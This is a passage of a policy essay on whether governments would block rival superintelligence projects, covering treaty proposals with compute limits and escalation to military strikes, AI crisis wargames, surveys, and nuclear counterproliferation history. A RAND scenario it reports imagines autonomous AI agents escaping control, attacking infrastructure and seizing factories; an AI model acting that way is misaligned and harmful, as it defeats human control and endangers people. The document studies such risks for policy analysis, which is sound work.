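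Scher and colleagues propose restricting all large-scale training so that no one has to judge a project's purpose. Their draft agreement, condensed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is low, since about 30 models had already used more than ten times as much by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to move them into monitored facilities.

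Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to provide the same assurance. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

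This might work against large teams, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would work less well against a few researchers using ordinary computers to try a different approach to AI. A government that needed only modest confidence in its rival could accept that gap, but one that needed to be 90 percent sure might not.

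### From monitoring to force

The draft agreement starts with two members, the United States and China, and invites others to join. The two form an Executive Council, which decides unanimously and is supported by a technical body. The draft acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist. MIRI imagines a gradual start. Both countries would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, later warn each other of major training runs, and then negotiate limits while testing inspection methods together.

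Under the full agreement, a suspicion could lead to force in these steps:

1. Inspectors, intelligence agencies or whistleblowers find signs of a violation.
2. The suspected member has 36 hours to acknowledge a formal question and five days to answer it.
3. The council can order a short-notice inspection, and the member must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions.
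5. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
6. As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force.

In an emergency, a member may skip to the last step. It must have credible evidence, limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the danger has passed. It may not annex territory or change the regime. The other members promise not to retaliate. *Article XII* of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has nearly the same wording.

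The sixth step applies to countries that never joined and to those that leave. A departing member must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so leaving the agreement does not free it from the ban. Scher and colleagues justify force as self-defense, which they say may require acting before a superintelligence exists. That stretches self-defense to cover preventive action against a possible accident. Members could agree to accept this among themselves, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had refused to sign.

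Yudkowsky and Soares expect the threat of force to make its use rare, because even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia and several other powers that believed their survival was at stake. They also note that even North Korea, which broke international rules to build nuclear weapons, has not used them. This offers limited reassurance, because a country can build a nuclear weapon without setting it off, whereas building a superintelligence may itself be the disaster. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that sanctions were not enough to stop North Korea from building its weapons.

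### Joint enforcement and great-power blocking

The unanimity rule makes enforcement very unequal. A short-notice inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prevent an inspection of its own territory. Either could also prevent the council from finding it in violation. Each could monitor the other through inspectors at declared sites and through its own intelligence agencies. But if China became convinced that the United States was cheating, its only remaining remedy would be to act alone. The council would review the attack afterward, and that review would also require both governments to agree. Between its two strongest members, the agreement therefore falls back on the unilateral blocking it is meant to replace, with the same risk of war.

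The United States and China could act together against other countries. Scher and colleagues think they would have to do so soon. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. Their precedents for using force are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Using force against Russia, India or France, which do have them, would be much harder.

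A weaker country could reasonably call this domination. Under Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty, countries that stayed out could not own or run AI chips that, without supervision, might lead to superintelligence, while members could own and run them under supervision. This version does require its council to report its reviews of Protective Actions to a conference of all the members, but the later draft by Scher and colleagues omits that requirement.

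Joint enforcement would still differ from ordinary blocking because the enforcers would accept the same ban. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons while the others renounced them, whereas here nobody would have superintelligence. But the United States and China would keep most of the chips and run the institution, and a skeptic could fairly ask whether they would still submit to the rules after everyone else had.

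Joint enforcement would also be the clearest case of states blocking AI development because they fear an accident, provided the enforcers shut down their own allies' projects too. If each power acted only against the other's allies, the agreement would continue their rivalry.

### Resilience instead of restraint

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller propose the AGI Rideout strategy as an alternative to both racing for AGI and agreeing to stop. They argue that much of the danger comes from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend defenses for the AI industry and against AI-enabled forces, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it. The strategy also aims to leave later leaders as many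 options as possible.

Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: making the attacks likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and rewarding restraint, for example by sharing technology. Mazarr combines all three in a related proposal called Resilient Equilibrium, under which the United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up with the other's progress and strengthen its infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks.

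Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so loss of control would first appear as a series of serious but separate incidents. Governments could recover and learn from these incidents, and bombing a rival's data centers would not prevent them. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks may be cheap and nearly impossible to defend against, and that a superintelligence might invent attacks nobody had prepared for.

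The two approaches would be hard to combine. Mazarr would have governments hide, disperse and harden AI facilities so that no enemy could destroy them in a first strike, while Scher and colleagues would have them gather chips in a few known places where inspectors could watch them. A government that had dispersed its data centers would struggle to prove that it had stopped using them to train more powerful AI, and gathering the chips for inspectors would make them easier to bomb.

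## What officials and analysts chose in simulated AI crises

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so the closest substitute for evidence of whether frightened leaders would attack, bargain or race comes from crisis exercises. RAND has run a series called Infinite Potential, and Rich Girven of RAND says it ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. The players usually act as senior officials on the US National Security Council. Over two hours, they hear about a crisis in two stages and recommend a response to the president.

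RAND wants to learn what the government should prepare for, and Girven stresses that the goal is not prediction. But in two of the scenarios, the players had to weigh whether to work with China or against it, which is close to the choice in premise 4.

### A Chinese program to reach AGI in a year

RAND ran the game "Two Moonshots" six times. In the first stage, players received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to pursue a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second stage, a leading American company told the government that it had reached a level of performance it considered AGI, and asked for direct support.

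*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

The five-premise argument predicts roughly the opposite. If fear of an accident led to blocking, the players most worried about safety should have been the most eager to stop the Chinese program, but they were the ones who sought a deal. The result better fits Sears's account, in which people seek joint restraint when they see a threat to humanity and try to get ahead when they see a threat to the nation.

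Players often recommended investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. These measures offered even the players who feared Chinese dominance a way to race China instead of blocking its development. Racing in this way carries much less risk of war than sabotage.

How aggressively the players responded also depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected the first country to reach it to gain a lasting advantage favored a stronger response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures, as Burdette and Demelash's work on leaders' beliefs would suggest. But the players couldn't easily tell whether such an advantage existed. They had to judge whether China's timeline was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted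 the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

The link between safety concerns and diplomacy may not be causal. Players brought their own opinions to the game, and someone who already distrusted China may have played down the danger to humanity because it complicated the case for competition. Convincing that person of the danger might not have led them to favor negotiation. The findings also come from notes on group discussions, with no statistical test.

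The scenario also raised both fears at once. Researchers could separate their effects by telling half the groups that China had its AI securely under control and the other half that Chinese engineers were cutting corners. If the second half recommended sabotage more often, fear of an accident would be the likely reason.

### An attack by AI agents that nobody controls

RAND ran "Robot Insurgency" four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a separate report in the same series, lists 50 players: 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, while 11 of the 12 in the third were analysts, most of them junior.

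In the first stage, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

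In the first stage, the players' preferred response depended on who or what they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war that would call for an assertive response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

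The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking for its help. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive options. These reactions suggest that an accident could cause a war in a way the five-premise argument leaves out. If a Chinese AI escaped and damaged American infrastructure, Washington might retaliate before anyone established that Beijing hadn't ordered the attack. This could happen without anyone foreseeing the accident or deciding to stop a foreign project. The players, who saw part of this problem, wanted a way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks and a back channel to China that both governments had set up beforehand.

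The exercise is seriously limited as evidence about blocking because it begins after humans have lost control, while the five-premise argument concerns what governments do when a rival is still developing its AI. Once humans have lost control, blocking would come too late, so cooperation is the natural choice even for a government that would have sabotaged the project a month earlier. The players also had no known developer to act against, though they wanted to trace the agents' origin or owner, partly to rally other countries against a dangerous attacker.

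Players were willing to use force as well as cooperate with China. Smith and colleagues report that players in every run wanted to counterattack the AI itself, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. If the data center were in China, attacking it without Beijing's consent would look like an attack on China.

### Games with a Chinese team

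RAND's players had no opposing team. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers began developing in Oxford and Cambridge, separate teams play China, the US government, and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams commit to their actions at the same time and can keep some secret. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll typically decides whether it is safe.

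*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects three facilitators' observations from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In "quite a few games", the side in second place tried to stop the leader from finishing. In a typical case, China and Tencent launched a cyber operation to halt Alphabet's research or steal the results. Conflicts late in the game sometimes involved armies and, in a few games, nuclear weapons.

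Fear of dominance explains many of these attacks better than concern about safety does. The facilitators frequently saw states that were behind start a conflict because they feared that the leader would lock in its own power and values, even when the leader had worked hard to make its AI safe. That work should have reassured an attacker that feared an accident.

The Chinese team was more likely to respond with physical force when American companies neglected safety while racing each other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this can happen when the two governments disagree about the value of safety measures. That supports the idea that fear of an accident leads states to block rivals mainly when they judge the danger differently. But they add that it can also happen when a state's national security concerns outweigh its safety concerns, so these attacks can't be clearly attributed to either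 motive.

The games also give little reason to expect voluntary restraint. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered that option and many players knew the risks well. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat.

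Players also used milder forms of blocking. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris game with 12 players in which the US team blocked all chip exports to China within an hour. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Later in the game, no team was spending anything on safety research, so worry about a Chinese accident probably did not motivate the export ban. Across the 43 games, interruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and made the teams trust each other less.

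It is unclear how reliable these observations are. The three facilitators helped design the game and write the article. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe the attacks with words such as "frequently" instead of counting them. The rules set victory conditions for each team, which encourages racing. Most players were from Europe and the United States, and many were more comfortable in Western roles. Only one of the 35 games held at least partly in person was in Asia, in Singapore. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, which may be accurate or may only reflect what Western players imagine.

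Software is one substitute for Chinese players. In July 2026, in the exercise behind CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two House committees faced an AI agent that its designers had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The crisis was about Taiwan and cyberattacks, not AI development. Such an agent might imitate past Chinese operations well, but China has never had to respond to a foreign project close to building superintelligence, so the agent would have no example of that response to copy.

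The US government has held its own exercises. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, began a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Sullivan told TIME that officials met in the White House Situation Room to simulate how a race between the United States and China might unfold. The details are classified. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) has since recommended an exercise in which players would work out when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI program.

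### European officials and a national champion

Officials in allied countries have practiced for a different problem, in which the dangerous AI was their own. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second stage, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared. People could download and run it themselves, so the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

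The officials found it hard to act against a company they had backed. Doing so meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to check the company's own account of the risks. Their priorities afterward included independent testing of AI, agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, and international arrangements that could take effect quickly. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries.

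The danger in these exercises was criminal misuse, so they are not direct evidence about loss of control. They do suggest why a government might be slow to restrain a dangerous project at home. A foreign government watching would then have reason to doubt that the home government would step in, and that doubt is one of the conditions under which it might consider acting itself.

### What surveys add

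Surveys reach far more people than simulations, but their questions are often about what one's own country should build rather than whether it should stop another country's project. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in which 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. If another country were working on such weapons, 53 percent wanted the United States to build them too. Many respondents saw a rival's progress as a reason to race, but the question did not let them choose to interfere with that progress.

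*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is only a correlation, and the survey was not about superintelligence, but it suggests that public alarm about AI could coexist with demands for more military AI.

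People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most Americans see US leadership in AI as crucial. Yet after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, its chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment with a question about attacking a foreign AI project. The 42 participants came from a LessWrong channel on the messaging service Telegram. About half imagined being president of the United States and learning that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. In the scenario, China planned to hand control of its systems, including military ones, to this AI within days or weeks, and seemed to be hiding its intentions. The president's advisers unanimously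 recommended an immediate strike with "all available capabilities".

Thirty-eight percent of participants, or about eight people, authorized the strike. With a group that small, the share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Most participants refused even though the case for attacking in the scenario was about as strong as possible. Participants could have feared an AI in charge of China's military as either a weapon or a source of accidents, so it's impossible to tell from their answers which fear persuaded those who agreed.

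The participants who had considered the strike were more optimistic about cooperation afterward than those who had not read the scenario. On average, they put the chance that the United States and China would robustly pause AI development within the next century at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in the other group. For mutual inspections of laboratories, the averages were 28 and 23 percent. Across all four cooperation questions, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time. These were forecasts rather than preferences, so participants may have concluded that a close call would frighten governments into an agreement.

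## States that tried to stop rivals' nuclear weapons

Governments have had to decide whether to stop rivals from building nuclear weapons. Since 1942, they have bombed, sabotaged and sanctioned foreign nuclear programs, and their speeches and declassified papers show much of their reasoning. These cases are a useful comparison for AI because a nuclear program, like a bid for superintelligence, needs large, expensive installations and could shift the balance of power if it succeeds.

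### Which programs states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Three conditions made this more likely: past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and divergent foreign policy interests. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's database of replication attempts, other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict. That makes a calculation error unlikely but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps chose the right cases.

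States have rarely attacked rivals' nuclear programs. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts a little over a dozen attacks since 1941, all against the programs of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran or Syria. Most took place during wars already under way. For example, Allied commandos and bombers attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German program, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s.

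In about as many pairs of states, one came close to attacking the other but held back. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not agree. In 1994 American officials were prepared to risk war to stop North Korea's program, until a diplomatic deal ended the crisis.

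Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states. Yet many of the leaders in Fuhrmann's survey cited those risks when they decided against a strike. Indian officials feared condemnation, and George W. Bush declined to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007 because he expected "severe blowback". The two findings are compatible because the statistics count serious planning as well as actual attacks. Fear of a rival's program may be enough to make leaders plan a strike, while the risk of retaliation or condemnation determines whether they carry it out.

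### China in the early 1960s

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered stopping China from getting the bomb. Kennedy and his advisers discussed air strikes and covert paramilitary operations, and his aides raised the idea of preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). The options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Soviet leaders showed no interest, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

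Officials argued mainly about what China would do with a bomb. A 1963 study by B. F. Jaeger and M. Weiner, *Military Aspects of a Study of the Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability*, warned that a Chinese bomb could create political pressure on the United States to limit its response in a conflict. According to the National Security Archive, however, a State Department study concluded that the bomb's military value to China would be mainly as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory, and that existing US policy needed no change. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the State Department study favorably.

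In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities. China tested a bomb the next month. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant might not have prevented the test.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and "this country and this people would have been lost". Israel's leaders had first attempted diplomatic coercion, according to History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, and in 1977 they had approached Iran about joint strikes. Iran bombed the reactor on its own in 1980, after Iraq invaded, but did little damage. The Israeli raid destroyed it and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.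 Many officials and analysts condemned the attack, because France had supplied Osirak for peaceful purposes and the reactor was subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The computer worm Stuxnet was an attempt to disrupt Iran's nuclear program without bombs. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It had infected equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site, and made the machines spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran appears to have replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm together, and that Washington hoped it would help persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

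Iran repaired the damage from the Stuxnet worm and went on to enrich more uranium than before. The worm also spread far beyond Natanz, to tens of thousands of computers in other countries, although it did little harm there. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes Stuxnet as part of a campaign of sabotage, cyberattacks and killings of scientists that Israel has allegedly conducted since 2007. The campaign may have delayed Iran's nuclear program, but in 2025 Israel and the United States still decided they had to bomb it.

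### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce nuclear weapons within a year or even months, but he cited no evidence that Iran had decided to build them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, according to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026). The attack was therefore preventive rather than preemptive by the definitions in RAND's study of first strikes.

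American officials disagreed almost at once about how much the strikes had damaged Iran's nuclear program. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" it. A classified Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* reports that Trump cited an "imminent threat". But in a written statement to the Senate the following month, Gabbard (2026) said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the previous summer. She left this out of her spoken testimony, saying instead that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage.

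The second war hurt the attackers far more than the first. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, prices rose, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). A memorandum of understanding ended the war in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. The nuclear question remains unsettled. In November, Trump said that the United States did not need a deal, and an Iranian security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

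### Whether attacks delay a program or strengthen resolve

Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects, according to Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources. The attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraqi scientists to take a slower and harder technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. People often cite the strike as proof that prevention can work, since Iraq never got the bomb, but Iraq stopped at that threshold because it lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors.

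Braut-Hegghammer's account undermines the claim that the raid ended Iraq's nuclear ambitions. A defender of the raid can still argue that Saddam Hussein might eventually have sought a bomb without it, and nobody can rule out that possibility, in which case he would have had a working reactor to help him.

The evidence from Iran is also mixed, but it includes clear signs of delay. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the bombed facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reported that recent satellite images showed no sign of renewed enrichment and that Iran's above-ground centrifuge factories were still in ruins.

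However, Iran's highly enriched uranium, its most important nuclear material, probably survived. Before the February attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Iran could now produce a bomb in less than a year. Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026) reported that three months of war, whose stated aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb, had barely changed the agency's assessment.

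The attacks have also made it harder to know what Iran is doing. Inspectors from the IAEA had regular access to Natanz and to Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain, until the first strikes. Iran then barred them from the bombed sites, and after February 28, 2026 the agency stopped all verification in the country, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). In November the IAEA reported regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran stores much of the uranium, but it could not inspect them.

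Iranian leaders also seem to want a bomb more than they did. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) reported in July that the new supreme leader was seeking a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. His father had publicly forbidden nuclear weapons, but by November other political and religious leaders were moving toward supporting them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*. The war of 2026 cannot explain the whole change. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the previous leader, said he would back a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. He said this after the first bombing campaign, though, so the strikes remain a plausible cause.

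An attack can delay a nuclear program but also strengthen the target's resolve to continue it. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether the attacker is prepared to strike again before the target recovers, so a government that chooses force may be committing itself to a recurring war. Trump said in November that he would "do it again".

Strikes early in a nuclear program are the most likely to succeed, but they are also the hardest to justify as self-defense because the threat is still remote. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one main facility and were far from having a weapon, while Iran had several important sites and a stockpile of enriched uranium. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that countries with advanced capabilities may respond to an attack by intensifying their efforts.

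### Supplier controls, sanctions and pressure on allies

Most efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have not involved force. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries responded by coordinating their export controls in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The controls made nuclear programs slower and more expensive but did not stop Pakistan, whose engineers bought centrifuge parts through front companies. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

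Horschig concludes that sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programs but have not been effective against active ones. Dozens of UN resolutions failed to halt North Korea's and Iran's programs. After the United States withdrew from a nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, Iran sped up its uranium enrichment and exceeded the agreement's limits.

The United States has had more success with countries that depend on its protection. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, and Taiwan shut down a secret program in 1988. The United States has also offered reassurance, promising South Korea closer consultation on nuclear planning and a visit by a missile submarine in a 2023 declaration. Horschig notes that allies can exploit this and get more protection by hinting that they might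 build a bomb.

Fear of an enemy alone does not easily explain this pressure on friendly governments. American officials worried that an ally's bomb could start a regional arms race or draw the United States into a war. But they applied pressure selectively, helping Britain with its nuclear weapons and coming to tolerate Israel's. No ally was treated nearly as harshly as Iraq or Iran.

### Hostile use or accident

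The documents give little sign that fear of an accident has ever led a state to attack a nuclear program. In an earlier version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that states are more likely to attack when they believe the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Begin spoke of another Holocaust. The nuclear accident his government mentioned was one Israel might cause by bombing Osirak after the reactor had started operating, which could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

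Public statements could be misleading on this point. A government claiming self-defense has to describe an aggressor, so it has reason to emphasize hostile intentions even if it also fears an accident. The American papers on China are better evidence because officials wrote them in secret. They too focus on deterrence, Chinese aggression and American freedom of action.

In July 1963, while his administration was considering what to do about China, Kennedy publicly defended the test ban treaty by arguing that the spread of nuclear weapons would bring an "increased chance of accidental war". He gave this as a reason for countries to accept limits together. Horschig suggests that the risk of accidental use might also motivate states to take covert action, but none of the cases in Horschig's article shows a government acting for that reason.

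Bennett, in a chapter on assessing the risk of nuclear use, identifies thirteen close calls in which a weapon might have detonated by accident or without authorization. When American officials were most worried about losing track of other countries' weapons, they usually offered help. From 1991 the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, and after 2001 it helped Pakistan protect its arsenal. These cases show that a state that fears an accident has a practical alternative to force. They do not prove that such fear always leads to cooperation, because these countries already had the bomb, which made attacking them very dangerous.

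### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record shows that states will sometimes take great risks to block a technology, which supports part of premise 5. It also suggests that the target's strength matters a great deal. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict over new nuclear programs, finds that this conflict is more likely when the power gap between the two states is large, and that a rising state approaching equality with its rival is less of a problem than scholars had thought. A cross-national analysis published by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that the risk of attack grows as a state gets closer to a bomb and falls sharply once it has one.

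China and the United States already have nuclear weapons, which makes them safer from such attacks. The closest precedent for an attack on either came in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, when the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities but held back. A weaker country that hosted a superintelligence project and had no nuclear weapons would be in a position more like Iraq's.

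AI may also be harder to destroy than a nuclear program. Iran keeps its 60 percent enriched uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so bombs that wrecked its factories could leave the uranium intact. A trained AI model is even easier to move, because someone can copy it to another building before an attack. The chips needed to run it are harder to replace, so controls on nuclear suppliers are a closer precedent for AI than air strikes are. But if the nuclear pattern holds, such controls will work best on countries that have not yet built much of an industry of their own.

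The record gives the five-premise argument almost no support on fear of an accident, but this is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. If a bomb had exploded in storage, most of the victims would have been citizens of the country that built it, so foreign governments had little reason to start a war to prevent that. An escaped superintelligence would be able to reach every country.

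## States that tried to stop hazardous technology abroad

Civilian reactors, weapons tests and biology laboratories can hurt people in other countries even when no government intends it, because wind carries fallout across borders and travelers carry viruses. They are therefore a closer parallel to an escaped AI than a stored bomb is. Governments that objected to such hazards abroad have relied on money, trade, courts and treaties, and in the best-known cases none of them attacked the source.

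### Closing Soviet-designed reactors

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Two days later, before Moscow had announced the accident, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometers away detected the fallout. British authorities kept restrictions on some Welsh sheep farms until 2012.

Three of the countries that later applied to join the European Union were running eight old Soviet-designed reactors. The two at Ignalina, in Lithuania, belonged to the same family as Chernobyl's. The four at Kozloduy, in Bulgaria, and the two at Bohunice, in Slovakia, had a different design that lacked the strong outer building that traps radioactive material in an accident. Officials considered it too expensive to upgrade the plants to minimum safety standards, according to Industrial Info's *Europe to Fund Decommissioning of Dangerous Nuclear Plants*.

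The EU made closing all eight reactors a condition of membership (European Court of Auditors, 2016). Lithuania shut down its reactors at the end of 2004 and 2009, and Slovakia did so at the end of 2006 and 2008 (European Commission, 2011). Bulgaria closed the last two it had to close just before joining in 2007. The closures were expensive because the reactors had years of planned life left. The EU provided €2.85 billion in aid for 1999 to 2013 (WISE International, *EU assistance decommissioning nuclear plants Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia*).

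The closures were also unpopular. In a 2008 referendum, most Lithuanians who voted wanted to keep Ignalina running, though turnout was too low for the result to count. When Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine in January 2009, the Slovak government announced that it would restart a reactor it had closed days earlier, but it never did.

Fear of dominance had little to do with the EU's pressure on applicants to close their old Soviet-designed reactors. The EU wanted the applicants to prosper, and it let Bulgaria and Slovakia keep their newer Soviet-designed reactors, which suggests that officials cared about the safety of particular designs. The pressure worked because the applicants wanted membership more than they wanted the old plants. Lithuania ran its second reactor for five years after joining, which could have created a commitment problem, but by then it was subject to EU law,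 and the aid arrived over many years.

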